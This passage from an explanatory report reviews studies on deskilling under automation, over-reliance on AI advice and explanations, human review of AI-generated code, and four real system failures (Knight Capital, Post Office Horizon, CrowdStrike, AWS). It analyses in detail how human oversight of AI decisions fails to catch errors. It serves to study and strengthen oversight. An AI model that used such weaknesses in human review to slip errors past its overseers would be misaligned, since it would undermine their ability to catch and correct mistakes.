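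A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had detection software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

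| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed from its starting point by more than chance could explain. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that range. The Norwegian results therefore count against a lasting loss that large, although a smaller one is still possible.

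Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were tested in months when they used the software for some patients and not others, while the Norwegian doctors were tested after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the software is gone, and they cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. The problem would then be a habit of searching less rather than a loss of knowledge. A temporary loss can still do damage. An analyst whose agent fails in the afternoon, after she used it that morning, is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

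The Norwegian trial has weaknesses of its own. Three of the less experienced doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the final stage. The less experienced group was also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could hide a loss caused by the software.

These studies also bear on whether automation can teach beginners. In Norway, the less experienced doctors' improvement did not clearly last, so the software seems to have helped them without teaching them much. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with detection software later did better on quality measures than those with conventional training. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

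### More code and fewer comments

Software development offers far more data, though it records what people do and not what they understand. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose requiring AI developers to explain their work to independent auditors. To support that proposal, they examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to organisations that develop AI. When a programmer submits a change to such a repository, a colleague can review it and comment on particular lines before it becomes part of the program.

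The team followed 337 regular contributors. The median amount of code they submitted per quarter rose 183 per cent, from about 6,300 lines in early 2024 to 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. At least 17 per cent of changes in that quarter showed traces of AI. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI and 46 per cent for the others.

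Much of this fall comes from the length of the changes. The following averages, calculated from the study's monthly figures, cover changes that a person reviewed:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Comments per change fell by only about a quarter, but each change was much longer. If reviewers still read at the same speed and have no more time, many lines now go unread. However, the line counts include program-generated files and code copied from elsewhere, which reviewers may sensibly skip.

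Fewer comments can have other innocent causes. A reviewer may understand a clear piece of code and have nothing to say about it. Colleagues may discuss a change on a call, or an AI reviewer may already have caught the small mistakes. A reviewer can also leave ten comments about variable names without understanding what the code does. Bodkin and colleagues warn against treating a change in these figures as proof of poor comprehension, or stable figures as proof of good comprehension.

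Other figures in the study are less worrying. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without detected AI, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The pooled review rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the team gave more weight to repositories with more core contributors. The clearest decline was among accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and a fifth in June 2026, though the decline was smaller in repositories that were active throughout.

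Comments also measure only the reviewer's attention. The person who submitted a change used to understand it because she had written it. If an agent wrote it and she approved it after the tests passed, the reviewer may be the first person to read it closely. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". That is one person's account, but he works at a company that builds such agents, and the review figures can't show how many of his colleagues would say the same.

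### The missing test of security analysts

There appear to be no comparable measurements for security analysts. Banstola and colleagues, for instance, did not test how well the university analysts worked unaided. A vendor's or consultancy's forecast that SOC skills will erode can't replace such a test, especially if the company sells training or tools.

A SOC could run the test itself. Before it introduces an agent, analysts would investigate a random sample of tickets, and an experienced colleague would mark their verdicts. A year later, they would repeat this with the agent switched off and new tickets of similar difficulty. The SOC would need about 200 tickets each time to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in correct verdicts from 90 to 80 per cent. It would also need a comparison group without the agent to avoid the Polish study's difficulty.

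An agent also saves time that analysts could use to learn more about attacks. An employee at the accounting company similarly argued that people freed from manual work could study their subject in more depth. Its accountants did gain time, but they spent it on other tasks. They had no reason to study depreciation while the software was handling it correctly. A SOC that expects its agent to deepen analysts' knowledge therefore has to reserve some of the saved hours for study.

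### What fades, how fast and for whom

Staff seem most likely to forget what a task involves and how to work out why a result is wrong. They keep practised skills longer, as the pilots did with hand-flying. Similarly, a loan officer might still be able to calculate an applicant's debt ratio years after a model took over, but no longer think to ask whether the applicant's income is seasonal. An employer that tests only routine operations could miss this loss.

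People can lose track of a situation within a single session, and may recover once they have time to catch up. If the Polish result is right, doctors can start to search less carefully within three months. The accountants' knowledge faded over several years, though nobody can say when, and they needed about two years to rebuild much of it.

Among newcomers, programmers learned less with AI, while less experienced doctors showed no measurable harm. One likely reason is that the software took over more of the programmers' work. A doctor with detection software still steers the camera, examines the bowel and judges every polyp. The programmers could let the assistant write all the code, and the accountants had little left to do except enter data. A SOC agent that searches the logs and drafts the whole report is closer to the accounting software than to the doctors' detection software. New analysts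 who start with such an agent are probably at greater risk than experienced ones, because they may never learn the steps it performs.

None of these studies tested the same people often enough to show whether understanding collapses at a threshold, as Lin and colleagues propose, or declines steadily.

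## Do people who are shown a reason catch the machine's mistakes?

A loan officer may know how to judge a seasonal worker's income and still accept a wrong score because the figure on her screen looks final. Supporters of readable models and explanations expect her to notice the mistake if she can see the reason for the score. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and varying what they see alongside it. They look for over-reliance, which means following wrong advice when the person would have done better alone. Most participants in the experiments below were members of the public who did a short online task for a few dollars.

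### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the kind of model Rudin recommends, one that people can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a simple formula fitted to past sales. Some people saw the formula and its estimate, and others saw only the estimate. Both groups saw the same estimate for almost every apartment, so differences between their answers had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

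The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version also used six other facts, such as the distance to the subway. Both versions worked well for ordinary apartments but badly for those with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The researchers invented a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

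In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-fact formula understood the model well enough to predict its estimates best. Yet people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than people who could not. They also made larger errors on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People can evidently predict a model well, as data scientists had to do in the lending contest, and still miss its mistakes.

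A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had much the same results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were so busy with the numbers in the formula that they failed to notice when an apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they knew there was a model, then revised their answers. Those who saw the formula were no longer worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, half of the 800 participants saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The fourth experiment is stronger evidence for the overload explanation because it assigned the warning at random, whereas the third differed from the earlier experiments in several ways.

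Across the four experiments, seeing the formula at best made no difference to how well people corrected these mistakes. People with a model did better than people without one on ordinary apartments, but they would have done better still by copying its estimate. They did worse than people without a model on the real apartment with two bathrooms.

These results come from one type of formula and from people who don't price apartments for a living. An estate agent who read "$350,000 per bathroom" might have seen the problem at once. The experiments test how readability affects people who know little about the task, such as a recruit who learns lending with the model already in place.

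### Reasons that persuade people of wrong answers

A bank that keeps an opaque model would instead give its loan officer a post-hoc explanation. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to test such explanations on three tasks. One group judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, another did the same for book reviews, and a third answered reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone with an AI adviser saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to the law school questions.

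The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI alone 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation reached 88 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

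On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they became more willing to accept its advice in general. The averages hide this change because the gains offset the losses. If an AI is right 84 per cent of the time, a gain of one percentage point where it is right cancels a loss of about five points where it is wrong (84 ÷ 16). If it is right 99 per cent of the time, the same gain cancels a loss of 99 points, so average accuracy could rise slightly even if people who used to catch nine mistakes in ten no longer caught any. An organisation that tests explanations by average accuracy might adopt one that stops its reviewers from catching mistakes.

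Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the second most likely answer. When the AI was unsure, this made people less likely to agree with it, but their final answers were no more accurate overall. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one, so an analyst who doubts a "malicious" verdict still has to find out what the laptop was doing.

Several earlier studies had reported that explanations make people more accurate, but Bansal and colleagues found that the AI in those studies had been much better than the people it advised. In one, people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with explained advice, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. In another, on loan defaults, explained advice closed about two-thirds of the gap between people's predictions and the AI's. These gains are compatible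 with the later findings, because if explanations make people accept more advice, both right and wrong, accuracy will rise whenever the AI is usually right. But that rise does not protect an organisation that keeps a person in the loop to catch the AI's occasional mistakes.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) proposed in *To Trust or to Think* that people seldom examine each explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on their general opinion of it, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. If so, a better explanation won't help much unless something makes people read it.

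The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of its confidence. Others used one of three designs meant to force them to think: they answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

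| | No AI | Explained advice at once | Explained advice with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On questions where the AI was wrong, people who had no AI chose correctly about half the time. People who saw the AI's advice with an explanation chose correctly one time in twelve. When forced to think, they were right more than three times as often, but still far less often than people who had no AI. The explanations didn't prevent over-reliance, but the experiment can't show whether they made it worse, because everyone who saw advice also saw an explanation.

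Forced thinking hardly changed the overall score, so the people who caught more bad advice must also have rejected more good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was correct, people got about 72 per cent right with immediate advice and about 67 per cent with forced thinking. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The invented bank loses nine times as much on a default as it earns from a good borrower, so it would benefit if its officers refused a few more good borrowers but caught enough bad loans.

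Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design worked and how much people liked it, but the evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. On a five-point scale of whether people would like to use the system often, forced thinking scored 3.62 and immediate advice 3.78, a difference that may be due to chance, though people found the forced designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more also caught fewer of its mistakes, but this correlation doesn't show that catching mistakes made them like it less.

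When the researchers counted only answers that got both the ingredient and its replacement right, forced thinking clearly helped people who say they enjoy mental effort, but the gain for others was too small to distinguish from chance. In a bank, such a design may mainly improve the work of officers who were already inclined to check.

### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

Those experiments used advice in fixed formats. Language models instead write an answer with a fluent argument for it, and people can choose when to ask. Shaw and Nave (2026) studied this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The researchers put a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o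 beside each puzzle and secretly instructed it to give either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short rationale.

The first study tested 359 people in a university laboratory. People without the assistant solved 46 per cent of the puzzles, while those who could consult it solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. Those with access asked it about slightly more than half of the puzzles and adopted 80 per cent of the wrong answers they received. They were more confident than people without the assistant, although about half its answers were wrong.

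The 80 per cent figure exaggerates the assistant's influence, because many people would have reached the same wrong answer without it. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups gives a better measure, and there access to a faulty assistant lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points. People with access opened the assistant in only 53 per cent of cases. If it affected only those cases, it lowered the success rate in them by about 27 points.

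Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people stop reasoning and adopt the machine's answer as their own. The results show that people followed wrong answers, but not that they stopped reasoning. Some may have read the rationale carefully and found it convincing. In a SOC, an analyst who doesn't read the rationale needs a different remedy from one who reads it and is fooled.

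In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles than people with unlimited time, but when they consulted the assistant, they followed its wrong answers about as often (72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent). More time might therefore help analysts reason better without making them more suspicious of the agent.

The third study tested whether people would do better if they had a reason to care. Of 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right:

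| | Ordinary conditions | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the assistant | 42% | 64% |
| Solved when the assistant was right | 69% | 81% |
| Solved when the assistant was wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Wrong advice rejected after asking for it | 20% | 42% |

Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice, and people also followed right advice slightly more often, so they became better at telling the two apart, not just more distrustful. But motivated people were also much better at the puzzles without help, and with a faulty assistant they did about 19 points worse than that, compared with about 12 points worse in ordinary conditions. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant, but there is no sign that motivation made the assistant's mistakes less harmful.

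The study gave participants payment and feedback together, so it can't show which of them worked. The feedback would be hard to reproduce in a SOC or a bank. Participants received a wrong answer about half the time and learned of it within seconds. An analyst whose agent is wrong once in a hundred alerts has far fewer mistakes to learn from, and if the agent wrongly closes an alert about an intruder, the analyst may find out weeks later or never.

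### Are two heads better than the better one?

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of more than a hundred published studies to test whether a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than either alone, as supporters of approval hope. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combinations did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations gained when the AI was no better than the person and lost when the AI was better.

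The apartment experiments show how this happens. People improved on their own guesses by using the model, but they also spoiled some of its good estimates. To improve on a model that is more accurate than they are, people have to overrule it mainly when it is wrong, and the experiments suggest that they are poor at telling when that is.

The comparison doesn't establish Wilson and colleagues' inference that improving the AI may lead to poorer outcomes. Suppose analysts judge 80 per cent of alerts correctly, their AI 70 per cent, and the two together 83 per cent. A new AI gets 95 per cent right alone and 91 per cent right with the analysts. The combination used to beat the better of the two by three points and now falls four points short, but it makes only about half as many mistakes as before, so the new AI has improved the outcome. The organisation would now do better still, on average,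 by leaving the analysts out.

That supports judging automation by its results, but only where the organisation knows that the AI is better on the cases in question. Average results from many studies can't show whether trained officers overrule a model mainly on the groups it misjudges, such as seasonal workers.

### What oversight rules take for granted

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) applies such findings to policy. As Wilson and colleagues report, Green argues that these policies depend on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively. If they can't, the policy lets an agency justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that a person will check it, and then blame that person when the algorithm causes harm. For example, a welfare office that wouldn't let software cut people's benefits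 on its own might do so if a clerk has to click "approve". Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing" for the wider habit of describing a system as having a human in the loop to make it sound safe, without saying what that human can see or do.

The argument combines a factual claim, that people don't catch enough mistakes, with a political one, that a rule based on the belief that they do makes harmful systems easier to introduce. Someone could accept the first and doubt the second, since an agency with no oversight rule might have bought the same algorithm and run it without a clerk. A clerk may also help a claimant in ways other than improving accuracy, for example by having to listen to an appeal.

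Defenders of oversight can reply that the experiments mostly tested untrained people on short tasks. This objection has considerable merit. Buçinca and colleagues discarded the answers of 49 of their 260 recruits because they kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate. Nobody would lose a house or a job if a participant misjudged a beer review. In a commentary written with the help of an AI model, Jim Shimabukuro similarly objects that Shaw and Nave's puzzles are designed to produce a wrong first answer, and that few decisions at work are like that. A loan officer can also compare the score with what she has learned from years of experience with borrowers.

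However, some differences suggest that professionals might do worse than these participants. The participants received wrong advice between a sixth and half of the time, which should have made them suspicious. They worked for about a quarter of an hour, not an eight-hour shift, and those in Bansal's study learned after every answer whether they had been right. Expertise doesn't rule out mistakes either, since Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which experienced clinicians made errors because they used mental shortcuts, not because they lacked knowledge. Professionals may therefore do better or worse, and an organisation that relies on their approval should find out how many mistakes its own staff catch.

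Evidence from working SOCs is more encouraging about how analysts use AI, though it doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that followed analysts in a live SOC over time. The analysts used a language model to interpret what they were seeing and gather context, but seldom to decide the verdict. Similarly, the university analysts kept much of the agent's text but changed its verdict on a third of the tickets. Using a machine to collect facts before making one's own decision is closer to Buçinca's forced thinking than to approving an answer. Singh and colleagues recommend that tools show analysts evidence rather than recommendations.

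Analysts can also err by trusting a machine too little. Conklin and colleagues describe how staff who get mostly false alarms learn to dismiss whole classes of alert, including the rare real one. Their example is a sailor on a submarine who monitors the security of nearly a thousand connected devices. Some of his alerts concern faults that the crew can't repair at sea and that will never clear, so he starts to ignore the display. An explanation that makes advice more persuasive could help him, provided that most of the alerts it leads him to take seriously are real. The same explanation would do harm in a SOC whose analysts already accept nearly all of the machine's advice.

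### When a reason did help

Explanations did better on one of Bansal's tasks, which involved judging book reviews. When the AI misjudged a review, people who saw the words behind its answer were five percentage points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Unaided people would not have made most of the AI's mistakes on this task, and the researchers think participants noticed these obvious errors and learned to be wary. A loan officer might similarly benefit from seeing that a model refused someone for a missed payment when the file shows that the bank had lost the cheque. An explanation would help her much less with a subtle error in how the model treats people with two jobs.

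The warning in the apartment study also helped, and it did so by pointing out something odd about the apartment, without explaining the model. A bank could do the same for applicants who differ from the people in the model's training data, with a note such as "few past borrowers had seasonal income". The officer would then know where to apply her own judgement. This works only for oddities that the bank has thought of or can detect automatically.

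Reading a model can be more useful before anyone relies on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see how much their formula added for each bathroom, so they knew which apartments it would misprice and could invent one. They point out that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Seeing the same numbers distracted participants from noticing that an apartment was odd. The study supports Rudin's case for readable models for engineers and auditors, who have time to look for problems. It gives little support to the idea that a busy officer will find them by rereading the model for every applicant.

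At the moment of decision, much depends on whether checking the reason is cheaper than redoing the task. Suppose an agent's verdict is wrong on one alert in 50, and each mistake that slips through costs five hours of work to put right. An analyst can do one of three things, and the last column shows how much later work each saves on average:

| What the analyst does | Time it takes | Mistakes it exposes | Later work saved per alert |
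|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the agent's argument | 2 minutes | 10% | 0.6 minutes |
| Looks up the log entry it cites | 2 minutes | 60% | 3.6 minutes |
| Repeats the investigation | 30 minutes | 90% | 5.4 minutes |

Looking up the log entry is the only check that saves more time than it takes. If fluent arguments for right and wrong verdicts look much the same, it is sensible for an analyst to skip the argument. This was the case with the law school questions, where people could hardly tell whether the AI's argument was sound without working through the question themselves. By contrast, a search could easily show that the university's agent had invented a web address. With these figures, repeating the whole investigation becomes the best choice once a missed mistake leads to more than about 78 hours of work.

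An easy check catches mistakes only if people make it. In the meal experiment, the simulated AI made mistakes by failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised. Participants could see that something was missing by comparing the list with the photograph, yet they followed the wrong suggestion 64 per cent of the time when the advice appeared immediately. They had little to lose by being wrong. An analyst is in a similar position if she spends the two minutes on each check while her employer suffers the harm from a missed intruder, particularly if her manager counts how many alerts she closes.

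## What past failures show about missing understanding

Participants in the experiments lost little or nothing when they missed a machine's mistake. Four failures at real organisations did far more harm, and investigators or the companies have published detailed accounts of them. The four failures are a stockbroker's runaway trading in 2012, the UK Post Office's prosecutions of people who ran its branches, a faulty update to security software in 2024, and an outage at Amazon's cloud-computing business in 2025. Useful questions about each are what the automation did, who understood it, how long people took to diagnose the fault, and whether better understanding would have prevented or shortened the harm.

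People can easily blame a failure on missing understanding when it had other causes, because afterwards there is always some fact that somebody didn't know. Someone may have known about the fault and kept quiet, developers may have failed to test for it, or the software may have had the authority to do more damage than anyone could stop in time. Training staff to understand a system does little about these causes.

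### Old code on the eighth server

Knight Capital was a New Jersey stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software made millions of trades that nobody wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled its case against the firm, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier. (Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.)

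The software was a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which now had no way to stop.

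In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an older function called Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on each order that switched the function on. Over several days, staff installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth and nobody checked the work. The flag now switched on the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

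After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders to the exchanges for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded this, but the information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others.

The staff had some warning. From 8.01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Even those who did might not have recognised the name of a function Knight had stopped using in 2003.

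Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to an order. They couldn't quickly tell where it came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. The technology team then tried a common remedy for a fault that appears just after a release, and uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders kept arriving with the flag set, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

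Someone who knew that the old code was still there and that the new function shared its flag could have predicted this. Better understanding of the mechanism would have prevented the worst decision of the morning. The SEC did not say in its order when the team removed the code, so readers cannot work out from it how much money that understanding would have saved.

Other measures could have prevented the loss without anyone at Knight understanding Power Peg. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have averted it. The account where the trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the unwanted position grew at a steady rate, it passed the limit in about one second. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, so a person watching it had to know the limit by heart.

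Well before August, Knight's managers did lack one important kind of understanding, knowledge of the system's limits. When the firm assessed its controls in 2011, reviewers mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, staff left test data in another trading system after a weekend rehearsal, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken a rule on such controls.

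### Shortfalls that did not exist

Knight discovered its failure within minutes because it was losing its own money, but at the Post Office other people bore the losses. Its Horizon accounting system, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu and introduced in 1999, wrongly showed money missing from local branches. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran those branches responsible. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison, some lost everything they had, and some took their own lives.

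Horizon itself never prosecuted anyone. It produced a figure, and people treated that figure as proof, so the prosecutions were still automated decisions.

Some people did understand the problem. In the first volume of its final report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show losses or gains that were "illusory rather than real". It also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) quotes the inquiry's finding that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". The inquiry also found that Horizon Online, which replaced the original version in 2010, had bugs and that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew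 this (quoted in TechMarketView, 2025).

A subpostmaster accused of theft could not easily dispute the cash balance Horizon had calculated. Recounting the cash would only confirm that the branch held less. To show that Horizon's figure was wrong, she needed to know that the software had faults and which of her transactions they had affected.

Most shortfalls can be false even if the software is nearly always right. Imagine 10,000 branches where, in one year, 20 managers steal money and a bug creates a false shortfall in another 50. The bug affects only 0.5 per cent of branches, yet 50 of the 70 shortfalls, about 71 per cent, are false. An investigator who believes the software can't be wrong will suspect theft in all 70, while one who knows such bugs exist has a reason to check each case, even without being able to find the bug.

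It is hard to say how long diagnosis took, because some engineers knew about the errors before the launch, but the courts took two decades to put the results right. The false prosecutions began in about 2000, according to *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), an entry on Post Office Scandal, a journalist's blog. Subpostmasters won their civil case at the High Court in 2019, and courts quashed the first convictions in 2020. By 30 September 2026, compensation had reached about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

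Older software has taken even longer to diagnose. Some branches used a program called Capture between 1992 and 2000. Lloyd reports that the consultancy Kroll found in 2024 that Capture was probably faulty too, and that in October 2026 the government announced an investigation of pre-Horizon software.

The main cause in the Horizon case was secrecy, since the people who knew about the errors did not tell those who needed to know. Training subpostmasters to understand accounting software would have done little for them if they still weren't told about the errors. Automation bias may explain why others at the Post Office believed the figures, but it can't explain the conduct of anyone who knew the figures could be false.

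By October 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first of its six volumes, which covers the human impact and compensation, so the fullest account of who made these decisions, and why, is still to come. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, the inquiry's chair explains that he will not publish the next four volumes separately, because readers need them together to follow the events and decisions they analyse. The later volumes could change how much of the blame falls on concealment and how much on people who should have asked more questions.

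### An update that asked for a missing value

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that runs on customers' computers and looks for signs of attack. Many SOCs rely on software like this. On 19 July 2024, a Falcon update crashed Windows computers around the world, more than 8 million of them according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The company regularly sends files of patterns to its Falcon program, which compares them with activity on the computer. Patterns of one type could test 21 pieces of information about that activity, but Falcon supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every pattern of that type accepted any value for the 21st item, so Falcon never read it. Then one of the new patterns required a particular value. When Falcon tried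 to read the 21st item, it read memory beyond the end of the 20-item list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike's tests could not have found the fault. The company had chosen twelve automated test cases to represent normal use, and all of them accepted any value for the 21st item. A separate program checked each new pattern before release, but it assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 items.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the patterns anyway because it had run a stress test in March, it trusted the checking program, and four releases of the same type since March had gone well. But none of the four had used the 21st item, so no number of releases like them would have revealed the fault.

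CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so its staff soon knew at least which file had caused the crashes. This protected computers that had not yet received the update but did not repair those that had crashed. About 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Customers could do little to prevent this. They could run Falcon one or two releases behind the newest, so that others would meet any problems first, but the pattern files were separate from these releases and went to everyone at once, in CrowdStrike's proprietary format. A hospital that had delayed its software updates could still have had its computers crash if its version was recent enough to use the new type of pattern.

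Being able to read the file probably wouldn't have helped the hospital's staff, because they would have seen a reasonable pattern for spotting an attack. The fault was a mismatch between the file and the program. But if the hospital could have tried the file on 50 computers for an hour, it would have seen them crash and kept the rest running, even without knowing the cause. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers some control over when these files arrive.

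Delaying this update by a few hours would probably have done customers little harm, because it was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The usual defence of instant updates is that attackers move fast, which for some updates is a good reason to accept the risk.

CrowdStrike employees specified 21 inputs in one file but wrote code that supplied only 20. Both numbers were easy to understand, but nobody compared them. On the day of the crash, the company developed an automatic check that compares them. CrowdStrike describes the detection patterns involved as separate from its product's AI models, so the failure did not come from a model too complex for people to follow.

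### Two programs and an empty address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. Many of its services depend on a database service called DynamoDB, which other computers find through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and numerical addresses. Just before midnight on 19 October 2025, the DNS entry for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region went blank.

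AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the software that keeps this directory up to date. One program writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program work independently to put the plans into effect, so that the others can carry on if one fails. Call two of those copies A and B. The failure happened in five steps:

1. A checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, started to apply it and ran into long delays.
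2. Meanwhile, the planning program wrote many newer plans.
3. B quickly applied one of the newer plans, then started a clean-up to delete old ones.
4. A finally reached DynamoDB's entry and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check from step 1 was out of date by then.
5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was old, although it was now in use. This emptied the entry and left the system in a state where no copy could apply another plan.

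Each rule here is simple and sensible, yet an engineer could read them all and still not think of this sequence, which AWS calls unlikely. Readable rules help people find a fault afterwards, but they don't guarantee that anyone will foresee how the rules interact.

AWS engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's directory entries in 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the start. The automation could not repair itself, so people had to correct it by hand. The staff understood this part of the system well enough to fix it, but the trouble continued after the repair.

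Instead, the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Another AWS program tracks the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. Each server holds a lease, which the program renews every few minutes. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so the leases began to expire during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to restore them all and got stuck.

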